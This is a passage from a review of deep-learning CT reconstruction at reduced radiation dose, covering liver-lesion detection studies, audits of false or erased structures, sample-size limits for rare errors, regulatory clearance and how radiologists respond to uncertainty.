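The usual noise and sharpness measurements are also limited because, as Kc and colleagues point out, they were designed for linear systems. In a linear system, a lesion has the same effect on the image whatever surrounds it, but a network can treat a disc in uniform plastic differently from a tumour next to a vessel. *Improving visibility of small anatomical details* cites a phantom study in which learned reconstruction reduced noise but made it uneven in lung-like backgrounds and slightly lowered the resolution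 of faint objects. Phantoms also do not move, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Low-Dose CT Image Quality Using Deep Learning Reconstruction* notes, so phantom studies cannot test how a network handles breathing or a heartbeat.

### Small liver lesions at reduced dose

Liver metastases are a hard test for CT reconstruction because they are often small and only slightly darker than the tissue around them. *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019) found that lowering the dose made them harder to detect with older reconstruction methods. The next question was whether neural networks could make up for the photons lost at lower doses.

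Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, scanned 51 patients with colorectal cancer twice in one breath-hold, at 34.9 mGy and at 12.2 mGy, a cut of 65 per cent. Three radiologists read the standard-dose images, reconstructed with filtered back-projection, and the reduced-dose images, reconstructed with a neural network. They rated the quality of the reduced-dose images higher, but found only 47 of the 65 lesions no larger than 5 millimetres on them, compared with 63 on the standard-dose images. They found larger lesions about equally well at both doses. The share of all 161 lesions they classified correctly fell from 80 per cent at the standard dose to 67 per cent at the reduced dose.

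This design changes the dose and the algorithm together, so it cannot separate their effects. In their 2025 study, Njølstad and colleagues varied the two separately. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases at three doses (averaging 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 mGy) after a single injection of contrast agent, and reconstructed every scan with both an iterative method and high-strength TrueFidelity. Two radiologists with more than 20 years of experience marked lesions without knowing the dose or the algorithm. A third established which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and all earlier and later imaging. The table gives the percentage of lesions that at least one of the two readers found.

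| Lesion size | Number | 14.2 mGy, iterative | 14.2 mGy, network | 7.8 mGy, iterative | 7.8 mGy, network | 5.1 mGy, iterative | 5.1 mGy, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 mm | 115 | 90 | 91 | 80 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| Over 5 and up to 10 mm | 169 | 84 | 84 | 58 | 59 | 48 | 53 |
| Up to 5 mm | 64 | 67 | 66 | 50 | 45 | 33 | 25 |

Detection depended heavily on the dose, while the choice of algorithm had almost no effect. For all lesions up to 10 millimetres, detection fell from 79 per cent with iterative reconstruction at the standard dose to 55 and 45 per cent with the network at the two lower doses. The liver was also about 6 HU less bright in the low-dose scans because they were taken slightly later after the injection, which may have hidden some lesions. This difference in brightness cannot explain why the network did no better than the iterative method at the same dose.

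The noise measurements would have suggested the opposite result. At the lowest dose, the network's images had a pixel noise of 8.8 HU in the liver, compared with 11.2 HU for the standard-dose iterative images. A likely reason is that a network removes fine grain more easily than broad fluctuations, which resemble anatomy. Suppose that each pair of pixels in a 100-pixel lesion has a noise correlation of 0.01 in the standard-dose image. The formula for averaging correlated pixels then gives the lesion's mean brightness a standard deviation of 1.6 HU. Cutting the dose to 36 per cent raises this to 2.6 HU. If the network smooths the pixel noise to 8.8 HU but leaves the broad fluctuations unchanged, the correlation rises to about 0.08 and the standard deviation of the mean stays at 2.6 HU. A faint lesion is then harder to distinguish from noise than in the standard-dose image, even though the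 network's image looks cleaner.

### Where detection held up

Other studies are more favourable. *Low-dose liver CT* (Caruso, De Santis and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms in cancer patients. Njølstad and colleagues report that, at the standard dose, its readers found 32 of 33 very small lesions with a medium-strength network and 26 with iterative reconstruction. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, high-strength TrueFidelity significantly increased the number of metastases found by one of two readers. Both results concern the benefit of better images at a given dose, not whether performance is maintained at a lower dose.

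Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is it possible to use low-dose deep learning reconstruction*, tested dose cuts in 154 patients. They concluded that the dose could be halved, but that a 70 per cent cut left too little for faint metastases under one centimetre. Lee and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Qurashi, studied 296 patients using a scanner with two X-ray tubes, which delivered 67 and 33 per cent of the dose at the same time. Images from the weaker tube, denoised with ClariCT.AI, performed comparably to full-dose images made with an iterative method in detecting malignant liver tumours. Both sets of images had the same contrast timing, which avoided the delay that complicated the study by Njølstad and colleagues.

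| Study | Patients | Full dose | Dose cut | Result with learned reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | 51 | 34.9 mGy | 65% | Lesions over 5 mm preserved, smaller ones lost |
| Lyu and colleagues | 154 | 13.6 mGy | 30, 50 or 70% | Preserved at 50%, insufficient under 1 cm at 70% |
| Lee and colleagues | 296 | Not comparable | 67% | Comparable for malignant tumours |
| Njølstad and colleagues | 44 | 14.2 mGy | 46 or 64% | No significant loss over 10 mm, large losses below |

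Part of the disagreement disappears when we compare doses instead of percentage reductions. The "reduced" dose in the study by Jensen and colleagues, 12.2 mGy, is close to the full dose in two of the others. Lesion size explains another part, since an average over all tumours can hide a loss among the smallest. But dose and size don't fully explain why Lyu and colleagues found 6.8 mGy acceptable while Njølstad and colleagues found a clear loss at 7.8 mGy. A finding of "no significant loss" also doesn't rule out a real loss. With 115 lesions over 10 millimetres, the 95 per cent confidence interval for detection at the lowest dose runs from 79 to 92 per cent, so a real drop of ten points from the standard dose would fit the data.

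Dose cuts are safer where the target stands out. A solid lung nodule differs from the surrounding air-filled tissue by hundreds of HU. AuntMinnie's *AI takes low-dose chest CT dose even lower* reports a study of 100 patients in which using a quarter of the usual low dose made no difference to the detection of nodules in the categories that call for closer follow-up. Kidney stones also stand out because they are bright. In a study of 72 patients that Qurashi describes, scans with a network detected 96.6 per cent of stones at a dose of 1.28 millisieverts, compared with a dose of 5.49 millisieverts for the reference scans.

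Reviews that pool all these tasks can be too favourable. Coelho, Dinis and colleagues (2025), in *Radiation Dose Reduction in CT Exams with Iterative and Deep Learning Reconstruction*, collected 30 studies with 2,581 patients and found average dose cuts of about 58 per cent with learned reconstruction and 45 per cent with iterative methods. They rated 21 studies as having a low risk of bias, although none of the comparisons was randomised. The review counted measures of image quality as well as lesion detection, and one can improve while the other worsens, as Jensen and colleagues found. One chest study in Qurashi's review reported equally good image ratings after a dose cut of 81 per cent, but its patients were healthy people having check-ups, so it could not have shown that the network hid disease.

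### Audits of what a network removes or adds

Reader studies count the lesions that radiologists miss but don't show whether the network erased them. Ahn and Kim audit the network's changes directly by examining the residual, the original image minus the cleaned one. If the network removed only noise, the residual should contain no anatomy. An organ's outline or a vessel in the residual means the network changed real structure or put something false in its place.

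They trained a second network, AntiHalluciNet, to find such traces. Its training data came from 160 liver scans, with circular patches of fine detail cut from CT images and added to simulated noise. Its score is the average size of the structure it detects divided by the average size of the residual. On test images, the score was 0.57 where they had added structure and 0.02 in pure noise. They then used the network to test three denoisers on 30 patients' scans, where a lower score is better. Two published research networks scored 0.28 and 0.21, and ClariCT.AI scored 0.15. The paper's affiliations include ClariPi, which makes ClariCT.AI, so an independent replication would carry more weight.

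The method needs no reference scan, so a hospital could run it on every patient. But ordinary blurring also raises the score, which rose from 0.27 to 0.52 as Ahn and Kim increased the blur in their tests. A poor score may therefore reflect softened edges rather than a lost lesion. More seriously, losing a small, faint lesion may barely change the score. If a torso covers 130,000 pixels and the residual averages 10 HU, erasing a 100-pixel lesion with a contrast of 20 HU would raise the score by at most about 0.0015. A map of the detected structure could still show where the lesion was if AntiHalluciNet recognises it, but the network's training patches contained mainly edges and fine texture, which a faint, smooth lesion largely lacks.

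Kc and colleagues have a reference image for every case, so they can search for false structures as well as missing ones. They applied their patch comparison to 188 slices from one patient, after research networks had restored each slice from a quarter of its resolution. For the first network, which was trained on smooth-looking images, the comparison flagged 451 of 12,032 patches (3.7 per cent) in similar images and 787 (6.5 per cent) in sharper ones. They attribute the increase to unfamiliar data. But a second network, which they describe as trained on sharp images, also had more patches flagged in sharp images than in smooth ones, so sharp images may just be harder. The flagged patches are candidates for an expert to check, and the comparison missed some obvious errors in single slices that it caught in neighbouring ones.

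These rates come from an extreme task and should not be applied to commercial scanners. Qurashi cites recent work on low-dose reconstruction showing that algorithms differ substantially in how often they produce false structures, and that the dose also affects how often this happens.

### How many patients a rare error needs

If a network invents a convincing lesion in one patient in 1,000, a study of 44 patients has only a 4 per cent chance of including such a case. When a study of n patients finds no errors of a certain type, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. That limit is about 7 per cent for 44 patients and 1 per cent for 296. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients with no errors, all imaged with the same product, settings and dose.

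A reader study also counts only the errors that its readers look for. Njølstad and colleagues counted the places that readers wrongly marked as liver lesions, and found 21, 18 and 20 with the network at the three doses and 25, 15 and 24 with iterative reconstruction. These counts are mildly reassuring, and the third radiologist attributed the marks to real features such as vessels, bile ducts and fatty patches. But the readers were looking for liver lesions, so the counts would not have included an invented vessel or a false nodule in another organ.

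A thousand scans of one phantom can reveal a rare failure caused by noise, but not one caused by unusual anatomy, because the anatomy never changes. Automatic audits can cover enough patients to find rare failures, but experts need to confirm what the audits flag. A hospital that monitors its scanner after installation also scans many patients, but it rarely has a second scan good enough to prove that a structure in the first was false.

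### What regulators ask for

Makers need clearance or authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or the corresponding authority elsewhere, before they can sell reconstruction software for clinical use. In the United States, many imaging devices use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. This standard does not in itself require a probability for each feature in an image.

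Kc and colleagues work at the FDA, though their paper does not represent its policy. They list the tests that developers commonly use and judge whether each can detect hallucinations:

- Scores of similarity to a reference image, such as PSNR, cannot.
- Bench tests of noise, sharpness and HU accuracy in phantoms cannot.
- Reader studies and computer models of readers either cannot or have not yet been explored for this purpose. They test a specific task, whereas false structures are variable and often unpredictable.

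Evidence can also lag behind the technology. *Deep virtual CT workflow for evaluating AI* (Ezzati, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that most CT systems in the United States have gained FDA clearance for lung cancer screening over the past decade. At the time, the scanners mainly used filtered back-projection and iterative methods. Tests of those methods cannot show how a neural network reconstructs a small nodule.

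Qurashi reports that regulators increasingly emphasise oversight throughout a product's life, including monitoring after sale, because an update or a new setting can change its performance. He argues that assessments of low-dose reconstruction should also cover lesion detection and the effect on other software that measures the images. Until they do, hospitals have to do much of this work. He advises them to test each product on their own patients and tasks, record software versions and keep conventional reconstruction available.

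### How radiologists respond to doubt

The readers in the studies by Jensen and colleagues and Njølstad and colleagues saw only images, without uncertainty maps, posterior samples or lesion probabilities, so the results do not show whether such information would improve decisions. The closest evidence is how confident the readers felt and how often they agreed.

Qurashi warns that clean images can make radiologists trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, however, readers reported lower confidence in the lesions they saw on reduced-dose images, even though they preferred how those images looked. Such ratings can't help with lesions that have disappeared from the image, because readers can only rate the lesions they see.

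Agreement between readers can be misleading too. Njølstad and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.44 for standard-dose iterative images to 0.69 for the network's images at the lowest dose, even though detection fell. It rose because lesions that both readers miss count as agreement, and these increased from 59 of 348 to 143. A second opinion on the same image is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of uncertainty.

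A direct test would have the same radiologists read the same scans with and without a lesion probability, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. It would need to record follow-up decisions as well as detections, because even a perfectly calibrated probability of 34 per cent is of little use to a reader who treats it as "probably nothing". It should also include some deliberately wrong probabilities, because over-reliance can be detected only when following the software leads to a mistake.

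Posterior samples also take time to read. Ten samples of a 240-slice volume would add 2,400 slices, so an uncertainty map or a single number is more practical. But a map can waste time too, because some of the voxels it flags are false alarms. Most of those that Barba and colleagues flagged in their walnut scans were, and a radiologist who keeps checking false alarms may start to ignore the map.
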